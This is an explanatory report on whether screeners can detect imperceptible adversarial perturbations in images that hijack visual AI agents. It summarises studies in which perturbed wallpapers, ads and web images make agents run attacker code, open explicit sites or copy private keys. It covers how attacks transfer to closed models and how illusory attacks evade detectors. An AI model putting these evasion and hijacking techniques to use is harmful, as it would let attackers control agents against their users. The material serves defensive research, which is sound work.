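# Limits on detecting adversarial perturbations hidden in ordinary images

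## What is an attack hidden in an image, and what does screening for it involve?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes an AI model misread the image or produce an output an attacker has chosen. The altered image looks like the original to a person. Researchers first studied such changes in programs that label photographs. The changes can do more harm with visual agents, which are AI systems that read screenshots or pictures and then click, type or call other software on a user's behalf.

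Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, built attack images for agents that operate a Windows computer. Such an agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, uses a vision-language model (a model that takes in pictures and text together) to write the next action as a few lines of code, and runs that code on the computer. The researchers altered a square in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and, in another test, the picture in a social media post. When an agent captured the altered picture in a screenshot during a harmless task, its model wrote the attacker's code instead. One version opened an explicit website, and another tried to fill the computer's memory with junk. The attacker only had to get the picture onto the user's screen and needed no other access to the machine.

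Other attack images contain written instructions. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) reported that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, followed instructions written in faint blue letters on a yellow background. People miss the letters, but software can extract them from the screenshot. The same paper described an attack on another AI browser, Fellou, in which the instructions were plainly visible on a web page and the browser passed them to its language model along with the user's request. Fake pop-up windows are also openly visible attacks.

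There are thus three kinds of attack image: imperceptible perturbations, faint or hidden text, and openly visible injected content. If an image contains words, even ones too pale for people to notice, a defender can extract them and filter them for suspicious instructions. A perturbation contains no words and becomes an instruction only inside the model it targets, so a screener has to look for traces in the pixels themselves. From here on, this report discusses imperceptible perturbations and mentions the other two kinds only for comparison.

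Attackers outside the laboratory may not compute perturbations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 images on which the detector was uncertain, the study found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures.

### How small the change is, and why it works

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A perturbation is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to the first. Two measures of its size are common. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number; Aichberger and colleagues capped it at 25 out of 255. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it reflects how much the picture has changed overall.

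The two measures can rank the same two changes differently. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, holds 150,528 numbers. Moving every number by one step gives an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of about 388. Moving a single number from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both measures. The faint change across the whole picture is therefore larger than the change to one number by L2, but smaller by L-infinity.

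Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image altered in this way. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network assign a wrong label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a variety of photographs "ostrich". The typical change to each number was about 1.7 of the 255 steps.

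The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet networks still labeled about half correctly. Perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong, but computed against a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the attacker moves every input by the same small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every change then raises the total. If there are n inputs and their weights have an average magnitude of m, the total rises by ε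 × m × n. This shift grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε.

Random noise of the same size pushes up about as often as down, so most of the pushes cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical leftover is ε × m × √n. For the picture with 150,528 numbers, this makes the computed perturbation about 388 times as effective as the random one.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. In their best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% after an imperceptible change. Linearity may not fully explain why such attacks work. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

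"Imperceptible" means that people cannot see a perturbation, but a computer may still detect it. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020), a standard attack fooled a modern classifier on 88% of the photographs that it had previously labelled correctly. The perturbations had an average L2 size of 84, equivalent to changing some 7,000 of an image's 150,528 numbers by one step each, which nobody would see. Yet a detector network of a type developed to find hidden messages, trained on images from a cruder attack, flagged 93.3% of the altered images while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. A small perturbation can therefore still be detected, and an attacker can sometimes make a perturbation both larger and harder to detect.

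### The warden

The detector in that experiment came from steganalysis, a field in which researchers have worked for decades on detecting whether an object carries a hidden message. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary object, such as a photograph, so that its presence goes unnoticed.

In the standard story, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden inspects everything they send each other. A letter in cipher would give them away, so Alice hides her message in an innocent-looking picture. *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023) describes the modern version. The original picture is the cover, the picture with the message inside is the stego image, and the amount of hidden information is the payload. Alice and Bob share a secret key, which they need both to hide the message and to read it.

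The warden defeats Alice and Bob once she can tell that an image contains a message, even if she cannot read it. Covers, the images without a message, follow one probability distribution, and stego images, which contain one, follow another. If Alice could make the two distributions identical, no inspection of the images could tell them apart. She cannot quite do so with real photographs, because nobody knows their distribution exactly. Barni and colleagues conclude that every practical hiding scheme is imperfect.

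An attack on a visual agent has the same parts. The attacker is the sender, the ordinary wallpaper or posted picture is the cover, the screener that inspects images before the agent acts on them is the warden, and the victim model is the receiver. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as "accidental steganography", since the model responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights even when the rest of the picture is much stronger. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, applied steganalysis to adversarial images because of that remark.

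The parallel breaks down in several places:

- The attacker needs an effect, not a readable message. Bob has to recover Alice's text bit by bit, whereas an attack only has to push the model into the wanted output, and many different perturbations may do that.
- The attacker and the victim model share no secret key. The attacker works from the model's weights or from a stand-in for them. A defender who runs the model can also test a suspect image on it, while a warden without the key cannot do what Bob does.
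- One success may be enough. Alice and Bob want to keep corresponding, which hands the warden more and more pictures to study. A thief who wants one file needs one picture to work once.
- Hiding a message involves chance, so the same cover yields a different stego image nearly every time. A standard attack, as Bonnet and colleagues point out, always turns a given original into the same altered image.

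There is also a difference of aim, which Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, considered the main one. Alice's whole effort goes into making stego images resemble covers. A basic attack on a classifier tries to carry a picture from one label to another within a limit on size, and nothing in that goal makes the result statistically similar to clean pictures. They therefore expected steganalysis to do well against such attacks, and to do better the larger the perturbation. (Steganography papers usually call the warden "the attacker". Schöttle and colleagues reversed the roles to match the usage in AI security, where the attacker is whoever alters the image.)

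### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Whatever its internal method, a detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score is above a threshold.

Schöttle and colleagues built a very simple detector. It uses a fixed formula to predict each pixel from its eight neighbours, then averages the differences between the predicted and actual pixels over the whole picture, giving more weight to smooth areas, where prediction is easier. This average is the picture's score, and it stays low in an untouched picture because the predictions are close. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean images of handwritten digits, so that none of them would set off an alarm. No clean image in their later tests did so either.

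That caution made the detector miss many smaller perturbations. On attacks against an ordinary classifier, it caught 98% of the images when the L-infinity size was 0.15 of the full pixel range, 53% at 0.10, and none at 0.05.

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Moving the threshold moves both rates in the same direction. Suppose a screener receives 900 clean images and 100 attacked ones. The scores of the clean images form a bell curve around 0 and those of the attacked images form a bell curve around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally.

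| Threshold | Attacks flagged, of 100 | Clean images flagged, of 900 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84 | 143 | 84% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 64 | 45 | 64% | 5% |
| 2.33 | 37 | 9 | 37% | 1% |
| 3.09 | 14 | 1 | 14% | 0.1% |

Choosing a threshold selects one row of the table, which fixes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To improve both at once, the defender needs a score that separates the two curves more. A detection rate quoted without its false-alarm rate is nearly meaningless, because a detector that flags every image catches every attack. Bonnet and colleagues compared detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%.

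An alarm is less useful when attacks are rare, even though neither rate changes. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were attacks, the threshold of 1.64 would produce about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

Both rates also depend on which clean and attacked images are used to measure them. A detector tuned on one source of clean pictures may do worse on another, which steganalysts call cover-source mismatch. *Image Steganography Approaches and Their Detection Strategies* (2025), a survey of 456 references, reports that a steganalysis scheme can often detect only one hiding method, and that generalising beyond it is among the field's greatest challenges.

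### What the attacker knows

A test's results depend on what the attacker had access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from the target model's weights. Aichberger and colleagues did this with Llama models whose weights anyone can download. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong, but explains that it tests a system against the worst case.

A transfer attack does not require the target's weights. The attacker computes the perturbation on other models and reuses it, hoping the target will respond in the same way. In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one small network and fed them to others. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Transfer to agents can be much harder. Aichberger's team computed one image using three Llama models. It worked on all three but failed in every trial on a fourth model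 from the same family. An attacker who can submit images to the target and see its answers can also search by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods of this kind typically succeed against image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries.

So far this has concerned what the attacker knows about the victim model, which is separate from what they know about the screener. Someone may have every weight of the model and not know that a detector checks its inputs. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box and insists that defences be tested against them, because past defences have looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Bonnet and colleagues measured their 93.3% detection rate against an attack that took no account of the detector, so it is closer to a best case for the defender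 than to a forecast of performance in practice.

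## How much must an image change to redirect an agent?

The less an attack changes an image, the less a screener has to find. In five published attacks on visual agents, the researchers capped pixel changes at 16 to 32 steps out of 255, and the altered area ranged from less than 5% of a web page to all of it. These caps don't show the smallest change that would work, because researchers usually fix a limit in advance and measure how often the attack succeeds within it. A harder attack therefore tends to take more computation or succeed less often, while the pixel changes stay the same size.

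### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues tried to make an agent write a specific program in each attack, and counted the attack as a success only if the model's output matched that program exactly. The program that filled the computer's memory was 33 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), and the one that opened an explicit website was 52 tokens long.

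The altered square of wallpaper measured 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, about 14% of the screenshot. The altered picture in the social media post measured 900 by 900, about 12%. The limit of 25 steps applied to both, but the researchers tightened it towards the corners of the wallpaper square, lowering the square's average limit to about 3 steps. Averaged over the whole screenshot, the permitted change was 0.15% of the full pixel range for the wallpaper and 1.16% for the post.

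The researchers first computed each image for one user request and one screenshot, then for 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, and finally for three Llama models together. The ranges below cover both programs and both settings, except that the three-model test used only the wallpaper and the shorter program. The table gives success rates both when the model always picks the most probable next token and when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

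| Image computed for | Tested on | Most probable tokens | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | As above, with different screen-reading software | 40–98% | 24–71% |
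| Three models | New requests and screens, same models | 100% | 93–96% |
| Three models | New requests and screens, a fourth model | 0% | 0% |

The screen-reading software draws numbered boxes around buttons and text and passes a list of them to the model, so replacing the software changes much of what the model receives. The images often still worked after the software was replaced, and also when the agent reached them in the middle of a task. In one test, the agent had to open a browser and find the social media site by itself. On new screens in this test, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials for the shorter program and 42% for the longer one when the model always chose the most probable token.

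The "new screens" varied less than the name suggests. The desktop icons moved without covering the patch, and the posts below the altered one changed, but the patch stayed in the same place. The experiment therefore shows that the attack still works in new surroundings, but it did not test whether the attack works when the patch moves.

### Four other attacks

How much of the screen an attacker can alter depends on who the attacker is. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack, now known as WebInject, by someone who runs the website or has broken into it. Code on the page perturbs everything the page displays, and the agent then clicks where the attacker chose. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) assumed a much weaker attacker, such as a seller who can change only the picture of their own product. Some attacks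 in its 200-task test set, VWA-Adv, make the agent believe something false about the product, and others make it take an unwanted action, such as adding the product to the shopping cart.

In *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls an advertising slot or similar block of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screen. An image generator subtly redraws the picture in that block, and a perturbation then alters its darkest pixels, where people are least likely to notice. In *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls one picture on a technical web page and tries to make the agent open a terminal and run a harmful command, such as one that copies the user's private key or stops a service.

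| Attack | Region changed | Limit on change | Attacker's knowledge | Success | Measure of stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject | The whole visible page | 16 of 255 | The agent model's weights and the monitor's colour profile | 96–98% on five open models | Pixel limit only |
| VWA-Adv, through a captioner | One picture, under 5% of the page | 16 of 256 | Weights of a helper model that describes pictures to the agent | 67% on GPT-4V, 31% on GPT-4o | Pixel limit only |
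| VWA-Adv, by transfer | As above | 16 of 256 | No weights from the agent | 19% on GPT-4o when it writes its own captions, 10% without captions | Pixel limit only |
| MIRAGE | About 300 × 300 pixels | Redrawn picture, plus 16 of 255 on the darkest 30% of pixels | The agent model's weights | 95–98% for the proposed action, 70–97% when the agent must also pick the right button | Two image-quality scores and a study with 30 people |
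| AgentHijack | 700 × 500 pixels | About 32 of 255 | The agent model's weights | 84.5% for the text, 47.0% for a valid action, 20.3% for actual harm | Pixel limit only |

(The MIRAGE figures are for SeeAct, a web agent that first describes its next action and then finds the matching button.)

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the studies define success differently. In 600 cases, Liu and colleagues checked whether the model wrote the attacker's text, whether the agent's software accepted it as the intended action, and whether a file or service on the machine changed. One model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, wrote the attacker's text in every case, but none led to harm. With Qwen3.5-4B, 55.8% of cases ended in harm. WebInject's 96–98% is the rate at which the model named the click the attacker wanted when shown a screenshot, which is closer to the first or second stage than to the third.

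Success rates also depend on the test. Dai and colleagues had no access to the original WebInject code, so they rebuilt the attack and tried it on their own set of web pages. Their target was a written instruction instead of a click on given coordinates. The rebuilt attack produced the intended action in 34–82% of cases, depending on the model.

### What people notice

A pixel limit is a poor guide to how an image looks. Dai and colleagues therefore also used LPIPS, which compares two images through a neural network and is meant to track how different they look to people, with zero meaning no difference. MIRAGE scored 0.068, a visible pop-up window 0.093 and their version of WebInject 0.275. MIRAGE was also smoother than WebInject as measured by total variation, which is based on how much neighbouring pixels differ.

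In their experiments, extending the perturbation from only the dark pixels to the whole block raised success from 95.7% to 97.4%, but it also raised the LPIPS score, a measure of perceptual difference between images, from 0.068 to 0.106. Without the image generator, the score fell slightly to 0.060 and success dropped to 73.6%.

Thirty people then each looked at ten pairs of screenshots. In each pair, one screenshot contained a MIRAGE image and the other contained a different attack, and they picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of the 300 comparisons. Its worst result was against pop-ups, where they picked it in 8 of 60. (The paper's text gives 8 as the overall total, but its table adds up to 22.) The study shows that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than pop-ups, injected text or noise across a whole page, but it doesn't show that people would mistake it for a clean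 page, because no pair included one.

A detector could still catch a perturbation that every human judge missed, because it can average a faint irregularity over every pixel, while people look at shapes and colours. Suppose a perturbation shifts some measured property of each pixel by a hundredth of its normal spread, which nobody could see. Averaging over the 90,000 pixels in a 300 by 300 block shrinks the random spread by a factor of √90,000, or 300. The shift is then three times the spread of the average, which is easy to detect. The true gain is smaller because neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other.

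### What makes an attack harder

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pixel limits. When they raised WebInject's limit from 4 to 32 steps, its average success rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate was already 96–98% at 16 steps, so allowing a more visible change could add little.

Attacks also work more often when the altered picture takes up more of the screen. Wu and colleagues placed one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank background and asked a model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. The attack worked 29% of the time when the altered picture was a sixteenth as wide as the screen and 55% of the time when it was half as wide. Adding text that described the original pictures gave the model contrary evidence and cut these rates to 13% and 38%. An attack is therefore more likely to work through a large picture on a phone screen than through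 a seller's thumbnail on a crowded page.

An attack that needs an exact text fails if a single token is wrong, so its chance of success is the product of the token probabilities. Aichberger's team stopped computing each image once every token of the program had a probability above 99%. If each were exactly 99%, random sampling would produce the 33-token program 72% of the time (0.99³³) and the 52-token program 59% of the time. A longer program therefore needs a higher probability for each token to succeed as often. In the experiments, however, the longer program did not always do worse. When images computed for a single request were tested on new requests, it did worse than the shorter one on the wallpaper (33% against 66%) but better in the social media post (46% against 31%). No study here varied only the length.

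Requiring a sequence of actions seems to hinder an attack more than requiring a long text. In AgentHijack, the agent had to open a terminal, type the command in the right window and run it, and many attacks that had already produced a valid action failed to complete this sequence.

An attacker seldom knows what the user will ask or what else will be on the screen. For the malicious image patches, going from one request and screen to 12 of each raised the computation from 600 to 20,000 steps on the wallpaper and from 3,000 to 28,000 in the post. Covering three models took about 74,000 steps. The pixel limit stayed at 25 throughout. An attacker can therefore make a patch work in more situations by using more computing time, without making it more visible to a person, though a detector might still find a difference.

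WebInject remained effective when the researchers rephrased the user's request, succeeding 87% to 96% of the time across models and types of page. Its success rate fell slightly as they added more types of monitor, because they confined the perturbation to the area that all the monitors could display.

The attack was much more sensitive to position. Liu and colleagues moved one of their patches to eight places around the spot they had computed it for. The text attack worked in 11 of 12 trials at the original spot and in none of 96 at the others. They trained each patch for one position, so an attacker who trained for several might do better. On a real page, though, a banner or a different window size could shift the patch enough to make the attack fail.

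An attacker's pixels change before they reach the model, because the monitor's colour profile alters the values in a screenshot and the agent usually resizes the screenshot. Wang and colleagues tested perturbations that were computed directly on screenshots and then added to the web page, without allowing for the colour conversion. These succeeded in 0% of cases on all five models. WebInject overcame this problem by using a neural network to imitate the conversion during the computation, and succeeded in more than 96% of cases on every model.

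The success of the transfer attack in VWA-Adv barely changed with the resolution at which GPT-4V received the image. The attack in AgentHijack lost more of its effectiveness. Liu and colleagues attribute part of that loss to page rendering, cropping and compression, but they did not measure the three separately. These changes are accidental, and a defender can deliberately alter images more severely.

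### From open models to closed agents

Most of the high success rates above come from attackers who had the target model's weights. The companies behind the leading commercial agents do not publish their models' weights, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from other models. WebInject did not test transfer because of limited computing power, and Dai and colleagues name closed models as a limitation of MIRAGE.

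Adversarial images fool other models much more often when they are computed on several open models at once. Wu and colleagues computed their images on four versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions. GPT-4V described 71% of the pictures as the attacker intended, compared with 9–31% when they used a single version. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper on attacks against the price limits that users set for shopping agents, reports a similar jump. Success on GPT-4o was 13% or 16% with one open model, 41% with two and 45% with four. The paper describes these figures as rounded and descriptive.

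Newer closed models still misread such images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models: three from the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack tried to make a model identify the content of one picture in another. It succeeded in 66.7% of cases on average, against about 45% for the best earlier method. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows that the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude also described an altered image of a panda as a dog.

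The changes in some of these images may be easier to notice than the word "imperceptible" implies. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used public CLIP models to make pictures that misled Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, and a screenshot of any of these pictures still misled reverse image search. One picture showed legible fragments of words and a faint figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette.

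Changing what a closed agent does has proved much harder. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (April 2026) describes images that push a shopping agent towards the attacker's product. The images worked on open models and, to a large extent, on versions that other developers had trained further. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, however, the agent's choices stayed within a few points of those it made with a clean image. Both are small models, so the strongest commercial agents might respond differently. Written attacks show a similar gap. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

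Attacks that hijack open-weight agents have transferred poorly to closed ones, while attacks that change how a model interprets an image often transfer. A likely reason is that different models represent a dog in similar ways, whereas getting a model to write an exact line of code depends on the details of that model. Closed agents are still only partly protected, because an agent that misreads a product picture can buy the wrong thing without writing any of the attacker's code.

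## What is the best any detector could do?

An attacker can often make a patch more reliable by using more computing time, without making larger changes to the pixels. The size of a perturbation therefore doesn't settle whether a screener could find it. Information theorists treat clean and attacked images as draws from two probability distributions and work out how well the best possible test could tell which distribution an image came from.

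### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose a screener can see only whether a picture is smooth, mixed or grainy, and knows what share of clean pictures and what share of attacked pictures are of each type. These shares are invented.

| Type of picture | Share of clean pictures | Share of attacked pictures | Attacked share divided by clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 35% | 50% | 1.43 |
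| Grainy | 5% | 30% | 6 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, and a likelihood-ratio test flags every picture whose ratio is above a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it flags only the grainy pictures, which gives a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, no other test detects more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

Flagging only the mixed pictures, for example, would catch 50% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 35%. Flagging all the grainy pictures and six in seven of the mixed ones, chosen at random, would catch 73% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

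With real images, the table has a row for every possible picture. The theorem still holds, so the likelihood-ratio test is the best any screener could do if it knew both distributions.

### How KL divergence limits detection

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the prison warden's problem as a test of this kind. He measured how secure a hiding scheme is by the KL divergence between the two distributions, here called D:

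D = Σ P_clean(x) × ln( P_clean(x) / P_attacked(x) )

The sum runs over all possible images x. For the invented pictures, D is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3), or about 0.44 nats. Natural logarithms give nats. Cachin used base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. D is zero only when the distributions are identical.

Let a be the false-alarm rate and b the miss rate, the share of attacked images that the detector lets through. Every detector then satisfies

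d(a, b) = a × ln( a / (1 − b) ) + (1 − a) × ln( (1 − a) / b ) ≤ D

The proof uses the fact that processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. A detector processes an image into a yes or no. It answers yes with probability a for a clean image and 1 − b for an attacked one, and d(a, b) is the KL divergence between these two distributions of answers. So d(a, b) cannot exceed the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images.

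Solving for b gives the highest detection rate that the bound permits.

| D, in nats | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 95% |

At D = 0, a + b = 1, so the detector does no better than guessing. For example, flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of attacks. If the defender tolerates no false alarms, the miss rate is at least e^(−D), which is about 90% at D = 0.1.

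Even the best test may fall well short of these bounds. For the smooth, mixed and grainy pictures, the bound permits a detection rate of 47% at 5% false alarms, but the best test reaches only 30%. For the two bell curves used earlier to explain thresholds, D is 2 nats and the bound permits 90% at the same false-alarm rate, but the best test reaches 64%. A small D therefore guarantees poor detection, but detection may not be good even when D is moderate.

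A warden can do better with many images. If the images are independent and come from the same source, their divergences add up, so 30 images with a D of 0.1 each give a total of 3 nats. For any fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's miss rate on n images eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). That requires a test that weighs all the images together. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, noted that detectors typically judge each image separately and flag the whole series if any one sets off an alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, such a detector would wrongly flag a series of 30 clean images 79% of the time.

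*USAD* (2026) presents a test that compares a batch of images with a reference set of clean ones. It needs much larger batches when attacks make up a small share of the images, as do other tests that average a score over a batch. If attacks become a tenth as common, the average shifts a tenth as much, and the batch must be about 100 times as large to detect the shift. These tests have very little to average when they screen a single altered image.

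### Size, noise and the detector's knowledge

D depends on probabilities, so the size of a change matters only insofar as it alters them. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, therefore treat detectability and fidelity (how closely the stego image resembles the cover) as separate properties. In their definition, stego images are perfectly undetectable when they have exactly the same distribution as covers. Individual covers may still change, up to a separate limit on distortion.

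Suppose a picture is made of independent, fair coin flips, with black for heads and white for tails. If someone reverses a tenth of its pixels, chosen without looking at the picture, the result is also a picture made of independent, fair coin flips, so no test can detect the change. By contrast, if a program produces only pictures with even pixel values, raising one value by a single step makes it odd. A test can then detect the change with certainty, even though nobody could see it.

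Photographs lie between these extremes, because they contain noise that can hide a perturbation. Suppose a detector knows exactly what a 224 by 224 pixel picture would look like without its random noise. The noise shifts each of the picture's 150,528 numbers independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 steps. An attacker then adds a perturbation with an L2 length of 84, which typically changes each number by about 0.22 steps, roughly a ninth of the noise's standard deviation.

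The detector can run an energy test, which subtracts the known picture, squares each remaining number and adds up the squares. For a clean picture, the total averages 150,528 × 2², or 602,112, with a standard deviation of about 2,195. The perturbation raises the average by 84², or 7,056, which is 3.2 standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test catches about 94% of such perturbations.

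With a perturbation of length 232 in noise with a standard deviation of 10, the average total rises by 53,824, but the total's standard deviation is now about 54,870, so the test catches only about 25% of such perturbations.

A detector that knows the exact direction of the perturbation can do far better. It multiplies each leftover number by the corresponding number in the perturbation, adds up the products and divides by the perturbation's length. Most of the noise cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. The perturbation contributes its full length, which is 84 in the first case and 232 in the second.

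| Length of the change | Noise per number | Energy test, 5% false alarms | Energy test, 0.1% false alarms | Separation when the direction is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 2 | 94% | 55% | 42 standard deviations |
| 232 | 10 | 25% | 2% | 23 standard deviations |

At either separation, the test makes almost no errors. (The two lengths come from attacks that Bonnet and colleagues measured, but the noise levels are chosen for illustration.)

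A perturbation that distorts the picture more can thus be harder to detect. The longer perturbation changes the picture almost three times as much, yet the energy test detects it far less often because the noise is five times as strong. The information available to the detector matters even more, since one test can miss a perturbation three times out of four while another almost never misses the same one.

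If the attacker chose the direction at random, the energy test would be the best test. D would be about 5.2 nats for the shorter perturbation and 0.48 for the longer one, compared with 882 and 269 for a direction the defender knows. But an effective attack needs a direction that pushes the model towards the attacker's output, which leaves far fewer choices, and a defender who has the model's weights can compute some of them. On the other hand, this example assumes that the screener has the exact picture from before the noise. A real screener has to estimate it from the picture it receives, and any error in the estimate acts as extra noise.

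### Illusory attacks

An agent takes many screenshots during a task, so a screener can compare them as well as inspect each one. For long series, Cachin measured security by the average D per message. Wang and Moulin objected that the total D can grow without limit even while the average shrinks towards zero, and the warden then becomes almost certain to detect the hiding. If D is 0.01 per screenshot, 300 independent screenshots give a total of 3 nats, which is enough for the bound to permit a detection rate of 97% at 5% false alarms.

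*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker that intercepts and replaces what an agent observes at each step. This can change the distribution of the agent's whole sequence of observations and actions. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's expected reward as far as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the attack at or below ε. A perfect illusory attack changes some observations but keeps the divergence at exactly zero.

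Their simplest example has two states and a single decision. The world is in state 1 with probability 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state and picks one of two actions. The published results correspond to a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and nothing for a wrong action. Without an attack, the agent always chooses correctly and earns (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1 on average.

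An ordinary attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, so the agent earns nothing. But over 100 rounds, the agent would see state 1 about 67 times instead of the expected 33, which would expose the attack.

A perfect illusory attacker also shows state 2 whenever the true state is 1, but when the true state is 2, it shows state 1 only half the time. The agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without an attack. It earns 1/6 on average instead of 1, and no number of observations can reveal the attack. This works only because the agent doesn't see its actual reward while acting, since it could otherwise notice the loss.

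Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested the idea on four simulated machines, including a cart that balances a pole and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The agents observed a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than images. A detector trained on clean runs checked for observations that did not fit the machine's usual movements, and its threshold was set to give about 3% false alarms.

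| Task | Reward without attack | Ordinary attack: reward and detection rate | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387, 100% | −980, 3.6% | −1,205, 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9, 100% | 11, 3.7% | 30, 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644, 100% | −241, 0% | 6, 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762, 96% | −261, 1.6% | 679, 3.1% |

(The ordinary and ε-illusory attacks had the same limit on the size of each change. The limit for the perfect illusory attacks was five times as high.)

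The detector flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean runs. In these attacks, the attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, so that a pole leaning left seems to lean right. The attacker then simulates how a machine starting in the mirrored position would respond to the agent's actions, and shows the agent only that simulation. Everything the agent observes is consistent, but its actions control a real machine in a different position. The amount of damage the attacker gave up to avoid detection varied widely. On CartPole, the perfect attack did almost as much damage as the ordinary one, while on Hopper the agent kept about 70% of its reward.

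The ε-illusory results show only that this detector failed. The researchers adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity on each task. They also could not compute D exactly, so during training they approximated it using the squared distance between each observation and the one predicted from the machine's physics. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the ε-illusory runs but about 3% of clean ones, so the two kinds of run still differed statistically. A detector that also looked for suspiciously regular runs might have exploited this difference.

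People also missed the ε-illusory attacks. Ten graduate students watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart and marked any in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 81–83% of the videos with ordinary attacks, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks and 34% of those with no attack. With ten participants and false alarms on about a third of the unattacked videos, the study could have missed a modest difference between the last two rates.

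Few attackers of visual agents could carry out a perfect illusory attack, because it requires control over everything the agent observes and a good model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Someone who has broken into a website might come close within that site. A seller who can change only one product picture cannot keep the rest of the screen consistent with a false story.

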